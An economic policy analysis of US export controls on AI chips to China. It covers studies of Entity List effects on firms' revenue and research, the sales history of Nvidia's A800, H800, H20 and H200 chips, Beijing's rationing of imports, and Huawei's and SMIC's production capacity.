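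The size of the revenue loss is also uncertain. Hayakawa and Yang studied manufacturers and information technology companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, and found no significant change in total income after a listing. Assets fell by about 6%, but this result was not significant under a different method. They looked mainly at the first year, and they counted every traded company in a listed firm's corporate group as affected, which probably diluted the effect. Neither study provides evidence that listed companies grew faster as a result, but policymakers should not assume that each new listing will cut the target's revenue by more than half.

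Albertson and colleagues also found that, by industry, revenue fell fastest in electronics and computers, the categories most closely related to chips. Computer companies cut staff roughly in line with sales, while electronics companies kept more of their staff and their costs rose. The researchers found no significant change in assets or debts in either industry and suggest that state support may have protected some of these firms.

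### How a smaller company can innovate more

A company can increase its research while losing sales, at least for a few years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its revenue is 100 and it spends 10 on research. After the listing, its revenue falls to 42, and it raises research spending to 12 to redesign its products around Chinese parts. Its research spending has risen by 20%, and its R&D intensity has risen from 10% to 29%.

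Huawei's research spending rose from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019, the year the United States added it to the Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022, even though the sanctions hurt its sales and profits. Albertson and colleagues' averages are consistent with companies protecting their staff. A firm with 42% of its former revenue and 67% of its former workforce would have about 37% less revenue per employee. Some of the workers it kept may have been engineers.

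Listed firms seem to have paid for this partly out of cash, which fell by about half. A company that keeps drawing down its cash eventually needs new customers, loans or government money, or it has to cut research as well. Intangible assets partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years after listing. Albertson and colleagues suggest that new patents may be the reason, though they did not measure innovation directly.

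The 2007 rule covered particular goods and left importers free to buy most other American products, and the importers' sales fell by only about 3%. An Entity List listing usually applies to every product covered by the US export rules, and officials review most listed Chinese firms' licence applications with a presumption of refusal. A ban on one older chip would be more like the 2007 rule, but a company that depends on the chip, as an AI developer might, could still lose much more than 3% of its sales.

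### Do listed companies innovate more?

Most studies of the US Entity List find that Chinese firms do more research after being listed. Hu and colleagues found that R&D intensity rose by 16.58% in the year after a listing. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found increases in both research spending and patent applications between 2017 and 2022. Hayakawa and Yang report that Shen and co-authors reached a similar conclusion for high-tech firms between 2007 and 2020, and that Anwar and colleagues did so for listed firms more generally.

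R&D intensity, the ratio of research spending to assets, can rise without any increase in research. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in listed companies' research spending. If spending stays the same while assets fall by 6%, the ratio rises by about 6%. This could explain part of the increase that Hu and colleagues found, but probably not all of it, because they also found that spending itself rose. However, they did not adjust for how the companies Washington chose already differed from others.

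The findings on patents are also mixed. Hu and colleagues found that listings had little effect on innovation output, or even reduced it. Cao and colleagues found that listed companies applied for 9.9% fewer patents than similar firms, or 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such partners tended to apply for more patents than before. The effect was smaller for the most innovative companies in each industry, and in industries where China was already close to the American level.

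These differences help explain why the studies disagree. Companies that depended on American colleagues lost people who had contributed to their inventions, whereas companies that had only bought American products could develop their own. A ban on older chips mainly affects purchases, so the overall decline that Cao and colleagues found is a poor guide to its effects. Their result for companies without American partners is more relevant.

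Research may also move between companies. Another study summarised by Albertson and colleagues, by He and Lyu, found more innovation at firms when another company in the same business group was listed. A group might transfer engineers or projects to an unlisted subsidiary, so that patents fall at the listed company while the group as a whole does as much research as before. Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to sanctioned fields, but fell in fields that use the sanctioned fields' technology.

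In *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, Yu, Wang and Zhang studied publicly traded companies from 2010 to 2017. They found that export controls reduced innovation in the short term, because firms had worse imported products, less business abroad and less money for research, but pushed firms to do more of their own research in the long run.

None of these estimates is for chip companies alone. Shen and co-authors' high-tech sample comes close but also covers many other products. Samples of publicly traded companies can include chipmakers but not Huawei, which is privately held. Cao and colleagues' main estimates cover companies added to the U.S. Entity List between 2013 and 2019. Huawei and HiSilicon were added in that period, but SMIC was not added until December 2020.

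Most of China's toolmakers were listed too recently to have enough data. In December 2024 Washington listed another 136 Chinese firms, including the toolmaker Naura, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese chip firms play down impact of new US export curbs* (2024). Naura told its shareholders that the listing would not materially affect its business. Albertson and colleagues require three years of accounts after a listing, so their method cannot be used to test that claim before the end of 2027.

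### Patents and working products

Some Chinese companies file large numbers of low-quality patents to win subsidies or gain a strategic advantage, according to *How does equity restriction affect innovation quality?*, a study of listed Chinese manufacturers. Many of these are utility models, which protect minor technical improvements. Liu and colleagues counted utility models together with invention patents in their main results, while Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents. This may be another reason why one study found an increase and the other a decrease. It cannot explain all of the increase Liu and colleagues found, because granted invention patents also rose.

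Even a good patent does not show that a company can make the product in volume. A patent may describe a way to stack memory chips, but an HBM manufacturer must do it millions of times with few defects. Companies usually keep their knowledge of how to do that secret, and a firm under sanctions has extra reason to. Patent counts could therefore miss improvements in manufacturing and include inventions that never reach production. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

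The 2007 evidence on this point is especially weak for chips, because the controlled codes include instruments for testing silicon wafers but no chips or lithography machines. A Chinese firm might replace a test instrument or a machine tool after a few years, but an accelerator is harder to replace because it also needs advanced manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory.

### Conditions in 2007 and now

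Chinese inventors now have far more domestic science to draw on. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with earlier research papers. In 2000, only 1% of the matches were with papers from China, and 32% were with papers from the United States. By 2025, the Chinese share was 26% and the American share was 17%, and China was also ahead in semiconductors.

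The change could make Chinese firms respond more strongly to a ban than they did in 2007, because they have more knowledge to use in building a substitute. They might also build one without a ban. However, phrases in published papers are weak evidence of whether a company can buy a particular machine or operate it well. American research also remains important for older ideas. Of the phrases that were more than ten years old when they appeared in a Chinese patent, 41% originated in the United States and only 3% in China.

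Applying the 49.1% rise in R&D spending to a new ban on the H200 would ignore two differences from 2007. Many importers then were losing access to a product for the first time, while Chinese AI companies have faced chip controls since 2022 and have had several years to look for alternatives. Another ban on an older chip may therefore add less to their effort than the first one did. Controls on tools and memory also limit what extra research can achieve.

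### Subsidies as a rival explanation

Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to companies rose by about 23% after a listing. Companies facing the strictest licensing policy received more subsidies, while those whose suppliers could still apply for licences case by case built up their inventories. Research spending did not change significantly in either group. Of the groups in these studies, the second is the closest to customers with partial access, and its stockpiling suggests that it expected to lose that access.

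Subsidies make the effect of a listing harder to interpret in two ways. First, companies that already received more support were also more likely to be listed, probably because Beijing and Washington considered the same technologies important, so their research might have grown anyway. Second, if a listing itself prompts Beijing to pay more, the control has increased research, but through a government decision rather than through customers looking for new suppliers. Renewed American sales would bring some customers back to the foreign product but would not necessarily lead Beijing to withdraw the money.

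The same question applies to the 2007 results. China reformed its patent system in 2006, just before the rule, and officials may have favoured some of the industries that used the controlled goods. The response was concentrated in private firms, which makes direct state orders a less likely explanation, but private firms can also receive subsidies.

### A ban and its reversal may have different effects

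These studies measure what happened when Chinese firms lost access, so they don't show that restoring it would reverse the effect. A company does not return to its old position when access resumes, because by then it may have hired engineers, rewritten its software and helped a domestic supplier to improve. A substitute developed in this way can stay in the market after the restriction ends, as in Park's model. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of selling older chips, that if a ban made Chinese firms do more research, lifting it should make them do less.

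Lifting a ban is still likely to have some effect. Customers who found the substitute disappointing might return to the American product, and a domestic supplier that lost their orders would have less money and less practice. The size of the loss would depend on how much progress the supplier had made during the ban and whether its customers expected another ban. Offering older chips to a firm that has never looked for an alternative could therefore have a larger effect than making the same offer several years later.

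Companies that Washington has taken off the Entity List provide only a weak test, because there are few of them and many left the list because of clerical errors. Albertson and colleagues continued to count them as listed, arguing that the stigma outlasts the formal restriction.

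## Sales of older AI chips to China, 2022 to 2026

Between October 2022 and January 2026, the US government changed what Nvidia could sell in China at least five times. Each time, Chinese AI companies, chipmakers and officials had to respond to a particular product. The Chinese government rarely publishes its instructions to companies, so much of what outsiders know about the Chinese side comes from journalists quoting unnamed people, and some of their reports contradict each other.

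### The A800 and H800

Chinese internet companies bought as many of these chips as they could. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $1 billion of A800s for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia processors for 2024. They rushed because they expected Washington to close the gap in its rules, which it did that October. The threat of a ban brought Nvidia extra orders, at least for a few months.

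In the same month, Baidu ordered 1,600 of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators. Reuters later put the deal at about $62 million, little more than 1% of what the four companies had ordered from Nvidia. Baidu could still buy a near-copy of Nvidia's best chip at the time, so access to good foreign products did not stop it from trying a domestic one, although that access did keep the trial small.

Chips bought before a ban stay in use long after it. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after the US government ended sales of the chip to China. A company with a stock like that can delay switching to domestic accelerators, so Huawei's orders are a poor measure of a ban's effect in the first year or so.

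Beijing apparently let all of these purchases go ahead.

### The H20 on open sale

The H20 sold poorly at first. In May 2024, Reuters reported that supply was plentiful and that some sellers were offering the chip for over 10% less than Huawei's 910B. The lower price gave buyers another reason to choose the H20, besides its memory and Nvidia's software.

Of all the episodes since 2022, this one comes closest to what supporters of sales describe. Buyers could choose between Nvidia's chip and Huawei's, and Nvidia's put pressure on the price of Huawei's. When a customer took Nvidia's discount, Huawei missed out on an order. The discount also lowered Nvidia's margin on each chip, which left less money for research.

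Beijing began objecting to sales of the H20 before Washington did. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip and steering them towards domestic ones. The regulators issued guidance rather than a ban, partly because they did not want to handicap Chinese AI start-ups, and companies largely ignored it. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 set off a rush to run its models, for which the H20 was well suited. Sales of the chip were worth billions of dollars a quarter by the time Washington stopped them.

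The guidance came about seven months before the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20, so Beijing's resistance must have begun for an earlier reason, possibly the bans of 2022 and 2023.

### The H20's ban and return

The licence requirement took customers by surprise. Firms that had built their systems around the chip were suddenly exposed, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's review of Chinese commentary, published by Georgetown University. Less than two weeks later, Reuters reported that Huawei planned to start mass shipments of its newer 910C accelerator as early as May. Huawei must have designed the 910C and arranged its production long before, so the ban cannot explain all of its later sales, although it probably made customers easier to find.

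The US government reversed its position in July. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, talked of getting Chinese developers "addicted" and said that China would not get America's best, second-best or even third-best chips. The Financial Times reported in August that some Chinese leaders had found the remarks insulting, and that regulators had responded by discouraging purchases of the H20.

The public explanation was security. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 contained "backdoors", hidden features that might let an outsider track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied the claims. According to Wang and Delach, *People's Daily* asked in a commentary the next month how China could trust the company without convincing proof.

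The insult is unlikely to have been the main cause, because regulators had been giving companies similar advice since 2024, but it may help explain why they began pressing companies much harder. Security worries may also be sincere, given that some American politicians wanted to require location tracking in exported chips. Lutnick had also publicly confirmed what Chinese officials already suspected, that American officials wanted the sales to keep China dependent on American technology. This gave Beijing a reason to refuse the chips. In July 2025 a *People's Daily* interview warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in its customers, and called for Chinese developer tools to replace it.

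Companies complied this time. From August to October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, roughly 1% of what it had sold in the quarter of the ban. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that large orders had never materialised because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that the company expected no change in the following quarter.

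If the geopolitics Kress cited stopped the sales, customers still wanted the H20 but their government kept them from buying it. If competition, her other reason, stopped them, either Chinese chipmakers had won those customers over during the three-month ban or the H20 had become too old to be worth buying.

Another weakened chip, the RTX 6000D, raises the same difficulty. According to Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, Nvidia released it in mid-2025, and Chinese companies held back because they thought it too expensive for its performance. In September 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies to stop testing and ordering it. Both accounts may be true, since the regulator would have lost little by forbidding a chip that companies didn't much want. Companies may also have found it convenient to call the chip overpriced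 once it was forbidden.

### The H200: large approvals, small deliveries

President Trump said he had told Xi Jinping about the H200 decision of December 2025 and that Xi had responded favourably, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Chinese officials had evidently not settled on an answer. That month they called Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to emergency meetings and asked how many of the chips they needed, Liu reported in *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies*.

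Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 H200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims*. Orders from all Chinese companies passed two million, according to Edwards (2026), *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips*.

Chinese officials changed their instructions on buying Nvidia's H200 chip several times in January 2026. The Information reported that they first asked companies to suspend their purchase plans, and a week later told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research. Customs officers told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country. On 28 January, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, and that other companies were queuing for approval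 (carried in TRT World, *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy*, 2026). Permission was given while Jensen Huang was visiting China, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent*.

Hardly any chip sales followed the January approvals. Wang and Delach write that the approvals were restrictive and that the companies had not turned them into purchase orders. Six months later, Liu wrote in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount* that Beijing had not yet allowed local companies to buy any of the chips. The reports most likely differ because the January approvals were agreements in principle whose conditions the two sides never settled.

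Washington also delayed sales. In February the State Department pressed for tighter terms, and customers could not get licences until a national security review was finished. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, but Nvidia had yet to make a delivery, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing was therefore not solely responsible for the lack of orders in the first months of the year. From May the American licences were in place, and the main obstacle was on the Chinese side.

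In July Beijing relented slightly and planned to admit fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Quaggin reported that the quantity shipped was still "trivial" when Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security testified to Congress the following week. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received their first chips, about 10,000 apiece. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* described the previous eight months as a period of licences "that moved almost nothing".

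| Date | What the number counts | H200 chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Orders from Chinese companies | More than 2 million | Edwards |
| 28 January 2026 | Beijing's approvals for three companies | More than 400,000 | TRT World |
| May 2026 | US licences, at 75,000 for each of ten firms | About 750,000 | Calculated from TrendForce |
| July 2026 | Beijing's planned total | Fewer than 200,000 | Trivium China |
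| August 2026 | Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent | About 20,000 | TechRepublic |
| November 2026 | Chips in storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |

The US limit on H200 sales is uncertain. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA H200 Imports* (2026) gives 75,000 chips for each licensed buyer. *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026) repeats that number but also quotes the Financial Times's figure of 100,000. With either number, the United States was willing to license several times as many chips as China was willing to let in.

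By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong warehouses, and several internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An eight-chip server cost more than 6 million yuan (around $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year before. That price shows that weak demand did not cause the stockpile, even though the H200 went on sale in 2024.

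Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China between August and October are consistent with these reports. A third of the November server price is about $300,000, or $37,500 per chip, including its share of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, enough for half a dozen companies to have 10,000 each. That total would also mean that Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong stock as sold to Chinese customers.

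### Nvidia stops shipping

Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November 2026 that the company had no current plans to ship more licensed Hopper chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia may have had several reasons for stopping the shipments. Beijing was admitting so few chips that the business may not have been worth the trouble, especially with a 25% tariff on each one. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales for months, was no longer there to defend them. Washington had just issued its rule on remote access, and a new chief executive might well have wanted to avoid an argument over China. Nvidia could also sell more of its newer products than it could make, although the H200s in Hong Kong had already been made, so stopping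 their shipment freed no factory time.

The November halt gave Chinese buyers a new reason for uncertainty. Washington had withdrawn permission to sell earlier chips, but this time the supplier itself stopped while its licences were still valid. Anyone in Beijing who had argued against relying on the H200 could cite the halt as evidence.

### How Beijing controls purchases

Chinese officials relied on giving advice in 2024, but by 2026 they could decide how many chips entered the country, who received them, where they ran and what they were used for.

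The strongest of these powers is approval of individual orders. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, reviews each order for servers with H200s, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). The commission can admit more chips when Chinese AI companies fall behind and fewer when Huawei has stock to sell, without announcing a policy change. This makes it hard for suppliers to plan. In August, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told customers they could order H200 products again, but each order still needed the commission's approval.

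Applicants also have to explain why they need an Nvidia chip when a Chinese one exists (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). A company training a very large model can do this easily, but one that wants to run a chatbot will struggle. The explanations also give officials a list of tasks that domestic chips can't yet do, which they could pass on to Huawei or use to decide when to stop approving imports.

Under Beijing's policy, companies may use the H200 for training but should run finished models, a step called inference, on Chinese processors. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) adds that the chips may process only public data, not customer information. Trivium, a research firm, calls the policy "just enough" because domestic chipmakers keep the inference market and the limit on the number of H200s stops Nvidia from crowding them out of training as well.

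A restriction on how chips are used is hard to enforce, because the same chip can both train a model and answer users' questions. Limiting the number of chips is more reliable. A large internet company limited to 10,000 H200s will probably use them for training anyway, because it has no good alternative for that work.

Beijing has also told companies to keep most of their American allotment outside the mainland. Hong Kong has its own customs border, so engineers in Shenzhen can use chips there over a network without importing them into the mainland. But Hong Kong is short of power, which makes this permission much less useful than it sounds. TechRepublic gives the city's installed data-centre capacity as about 581 megawatts. The 600,000 chips in storage would draw about 700 watts each, or 420 megawatts, which is 72% of that capacity before adding cooling or the rest of the server.

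It's not obvious how this arrangement helps Chinese chipmakers. A company that trains its model on H200s doesn't use domestic chips for that job, whether the H200s are in Hong Kong or Beijing. The benefit to Huawei must come mainly from the shortage of space, or from keeping new mainland data centres free for Chinese hardware.

Data-centre rules cover chips that import checks would miss, such as those already in the country. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres with state funding, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any they had installed. The Financial Times described a less direct measure in March 2025, when the NDRC was advising companies to equip new data centres with chips that met energy-efficiency standards, which the H20 did not meet.

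The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese accelerators needed 30% to 50% more electricity than the H20 to generate the same amount of text, and that several provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. With the full subsidy, a company using 50% more electricity would pay 25% less for power than an H20 user paying the normal rate, though electricity is only part of the cost of a data centre.

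In January 2026 officials also discussed requiring companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200. Under such a rule, selling more H200s would have brought Huawei more orders, whereas imports usually take orders away from domestic chipmakers. A shortage of Chinese chips would also have held up H200 imports, because companies would have needed both. Nobody has reported that Beijing adopted the idea.

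### Why Beijing limits imports

One explanation is that Beijing protects its chipmakers regardless of what Washington permits. The best evidence is the Hong Kong stockpile, since a government that cared only about computing power would not leave 600,000 accelerators in warehouses while companies paid triple for smuggled or resold ones. The 2024 guidance on the H20 also fits this explanation, because it came when the chip was freely on sale. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for domestic chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

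Beijing's protection of its chipmakers was weak at first. Chinese companies spent billions of dollars on H20s after officials had advised against it, and nobody seems to have punished them. Beijing could have enforced the advice in 2024, but either it cared less about protecting its chipmakers then, or it judged that domestic chips were not good enough to force on anyone.

Several analysts prefer a second explanation, that Beijing buys foreign chips only to fill gaps in domestic supply. The analysts Feng interviewed describe the July 2026 easing as a temporary response to a shortage of training chips. Shi Shenchang, a lawyer in Shanghai who works on export controls, said that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the country's computing gap in the near term. The timing supports this explanation, because American policy on the H200 did not loosen between May and July, while Chinese AI companies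 were under growing pressure to keep up with American models. Liu attributes the approvals to a shortage caused by soaring demand.

This account does not explain why such a large shortage remained. Companies had asked for more than twice as many chips as Beijing planned to let in, and prices kept rising after the first deliveries. Beijing eased only the part of the shortage that threatened its leading AI developers, so other companies had to pay more or wait for Huawei's chips.

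The two explanations work better together. Beijing's protection of its own chipmakers explains why imports are generally low, while shortages of domestic chips explain why imports change over time. Since at least 2025, Beijing has restricted even some imports that its own industry cannot replace.

A third explanation is that Chinese buyers will not come to depend on a supply that American officials can withdraw. Chinese state media often make this argument. According to Wang and Delach, the *Economic Daily* wrote in December 2025 that a temporary loosening could not repair the distrust left by erratic American policy. Wang and Delach add that, for Chinese commentators, the H20 halt is the clearest proof that the United States can quickly withdraw access it has granted.

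Chinese companies responded to the risk of losing Nvidia's chips by buying more of them, in 2023 and again in early 2025. A company that may be unable to get a chip next year has good reason to order it now. Goel reports that most of these companies still rely on Nvidia for training after four years of bans and reversals. Unreliable supply has not ended their dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

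A government, unlike a single buyer, has to consider what the whole industry will do if supply stops. Each withdrawal strengthened the officials who wanted to refuse the chips. That would explain why Beijing only advised against the H20 in 2024 but effectively blocked it in 2025. But the change could also be explained by better Chinese chips, irritation at Lutnick, or both.

A long-term American commitment to supply older chips might persuade Beijing to let them in if it keeps them out mainly from distrust, but would make little difference if its main aim is to protect its own chipmakers. Washington has never made such a commitment, so there is no direct evidence of how Beijing would respond. The closest it came was the January 2026 rule, which still left every sale to case-by-case review.

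### What else changed

A change in sales after a change in American policy could be a response to the policy or to the AI boom. Demand for computing rose so fast that Nvidia's Chinese customers and Huawei's could both be short of chips in the same year, whatever the export rules. The rush for H20s in early 2025 followed DeepSeek's breakthrough, and the July 2026 easing followed a series of strong models from American and Chinese laboratories.

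Chinese subsidies grew over the same period. Wang and Delach put the support for local chipmaking at as much as $70 billion. Alibaba released a high-end accelerator, the Zhenwu 810E, in early 2026, when it had Beijing's permission to buy H200s but had not received any. The company had clearly been working on the chip for years. Its engineers may have started because of the 2022 controls, or because the large American internet companies were all designing their own chips.

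The H200 episode provides little evidence on whether older American chips hold back Chinese chipmakers, the question that matters most to both sides of the dispute. So few H200s were delivered that Huawei's 2026 sales would be much the same whether or not the chip was a serious competitor. Any effect would have to be indirect, such as through Chinese chipmakers' product plans. In January, a chipmaker planning a new product had to consider that several hundred thousand H200s might arrive. By the summer, it could see that Beijing would keep most of them out.

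The H20's first year on the market gives better evidence, since customers could choose freely and its price fell below that of Huawei's chip. But that was before the shortage, so a discounted H20 may have taken a sale from Huawei in 2024, while in 2026 it would probably have gone to a customer Huawei could not supply.

The record is clearer on research funding, because licences alone did not restore the revenue that supporters of the sales had in mind.

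### Orders for a weaker chip

While the H200s were still in Hong Kong, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's slower RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards at about $11,400 each, over $35 billion in all, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is meant for powerful desktop computers, and its performance falls within American export limits.

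It performs about as well as the RTX 6000D that the same companies had shunned a year earlier. Kwon reports that the price of the older card doubled in China after Nvidia discontinued it. The supply of computing power had changed much more than the product, so the poor sales of 2025 are not good evidence that Chinese buyers had outgrown weakened American chips.

Nvidia will not receive most of the $35 billion. It is likely to give much of its capacity at TSMC to Rubin, its next generation of AI chips, and can make at most three million of the older cards for the whole world in 2027. Chinese customers have asked for more than six million, and one source told Reuters that buyers might get 5% to 10% of what they requested. For the three companies, that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Some of the demand is probably inflated, because customers who expect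 to receive only a fraction of their orders have a reason to ask for more than they need.

Nvidia plans to begin commercial deliveries of the cards in the first quarter of 2027. Chinese companies want them mainly for inference, the market Beijing has tried to reserve for domestic processors. Chinese officials can ease the shortage by admitting the cards or protect domestic chipmakers by blocking them. If they block them, it will be hard to blame low sales on a lack of American licences.

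## Whether Chinese chip output is limited by demand or by supply

When Beijing blocks imports of Nvidia chips, Huawei gains sales only if it has chips available. Even during a shortage, imports could discourage investment, because a factory planned now will take several years to produce chips, and buyers may have more choice by then.

### Sales in 2025 and 2026

Buyers in China received about 4 million accelerator cards in 2025, according to the market research firm IDC. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of them and Chinese companies 1.65 million. Of the Chinese companies' cards, Huawei shipped about 812,000, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the specialist designer Cambricon 116,000 each.

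Huawei's revenue from AI chips was $7.5 billion in 2025, and the company expects about $12 billion in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Huawei based the forecast on existing orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. It planned to make about 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips that year, which would not be enough to meet demand.

The forecast looks cautious. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks Huawei could also build about 430,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026. At the prices Reuters gives for the start of the year, those two products alone would bring in about $12.5 billion. Huawei has since raised its prices and plans to start selling a more expensive chip, the 950DT, in the fourth quarter.

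### Nvidia's share of the market

Published figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market range from 66% to zero, mostly because they refer to different dates. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* collects several of them.

| Nvidia's share | Period | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 2024 | Estimate by the investment firm Bernstein |
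| 55% | 2025 | IDC's count of cards shipped |
| 40% | 2025 | Bernstein's estimate |
| 8% | 2026 | Bernstein's forecast from early in the year |
| Zero | May 2026 | Jensen Huang's description of current sales |

The two figures for 2025 probably differ because Bernstein estimated the value of sales, while IDC counted units. A cheap graphics card therefore counts as much in IDC's figure as Huawei's best accelerator.

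Huang's "zero" was about right in May, when Nvidia had officially shipped no new accelerators to China that year, but it will not be for 2026 as a whole. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed chip sales between August and October would be about 10% of the combined total, close to Bernstein's forecast.

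Chinese firms can gain market share even while the country gets fewer chips, so a high share is weak evidence that buyers have enough. In December 2025 the research firm TrendForce expected domestic suppliers to take about half of the market for high-end AI chips in 2026. By August it expected them to take 90%, with their shipments up by more than 83%. If those rates applied to IDC's totals, Chinese firms would ship about 3 million cards in a total market of about 3.4 million, down from 4 million in 2025. TrendForce may define the market more narrowly than IDC, so this estimate is rough.

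### How Huawei's chips compare with the H20 and H200

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire puts the 910C's total processing performance (TPP) at 80% of the H200's. Epoch AI puts the 950 series at about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 8,000.

| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the H20 | Multiple of the H200 |
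|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,600 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR and 950DT | about 8,000 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

Huawei's newer chips are slower than its older one. McGuire suspects that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips inside China. Epoch AI says Huawei chose smaller pieces of silicon because SMIC can make them with fewer defects. The two explanations are compatible, since a company with a better factory would not have needed the smaller design.

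Neither computing speed nor memory bandwidth supports Tom's Hardware's ranking of the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200. Those two chips compute equally fast and differ in their memory, so no chip can rank between them on speed. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, which is half as much as the 910C's and less than the H100's. The 950DT's memory moves 4 terabytes a second, which is comparable to the H100's.

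A chip's actual performance also depends on software. Researchers at DeepSeek found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, less than its specifications suggest. McGuire expects Huawei to have no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until it releases the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027.

### Factory capacity and defects

Chipmakers print many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer, then cut the wafer into separate pieces called dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware gives a lower estimate of 50,000 to 60,000 for 2026, even though it includes less advanced processes of up to 22 nanometres.

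Many of the dies do not work. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of good dies (the yield) is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI uses the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies a D of about 0.26. At the same defect rate, the 910C's dies, at about 665 square millimetres, would have a yield of 18%. The 950's dies are about 400 square millimetres and would have a yield of 35%, almost twice as high.

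About 143 dies of that size fit on a standard wafer. At a 35% yield, 50 of them work, enough for 25 accelerators with two dies each. If 80% survive packaging, the wafer produces 20 finished accelerators. A tenth of SMIC's 720,000 advanced wafers a year would make about 1.4 million accelerators. At a 20% yield, Huawei would need about 18% of the wafers to make 1.5 million.

SMIC must also make phone processors and chips for Huawei's competitors. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC takes three for similar chips. At that pace, an order Huawei places in May adds nothing to that year's output. Still, the arithmetic supports Patel's claim, in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, that SMIC could supply millions of Ascends even at a 20% yield. Processors are probably not the tightest limit at present.

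### Memory and the foreign stockpile

Huawei's accelerators have depended heavily on foreign parts. TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in breach of the export controls. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel works, calculated that these were enough for 800,000 of the older 910B chips and 1.05 million 910Cs. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out within nine months.

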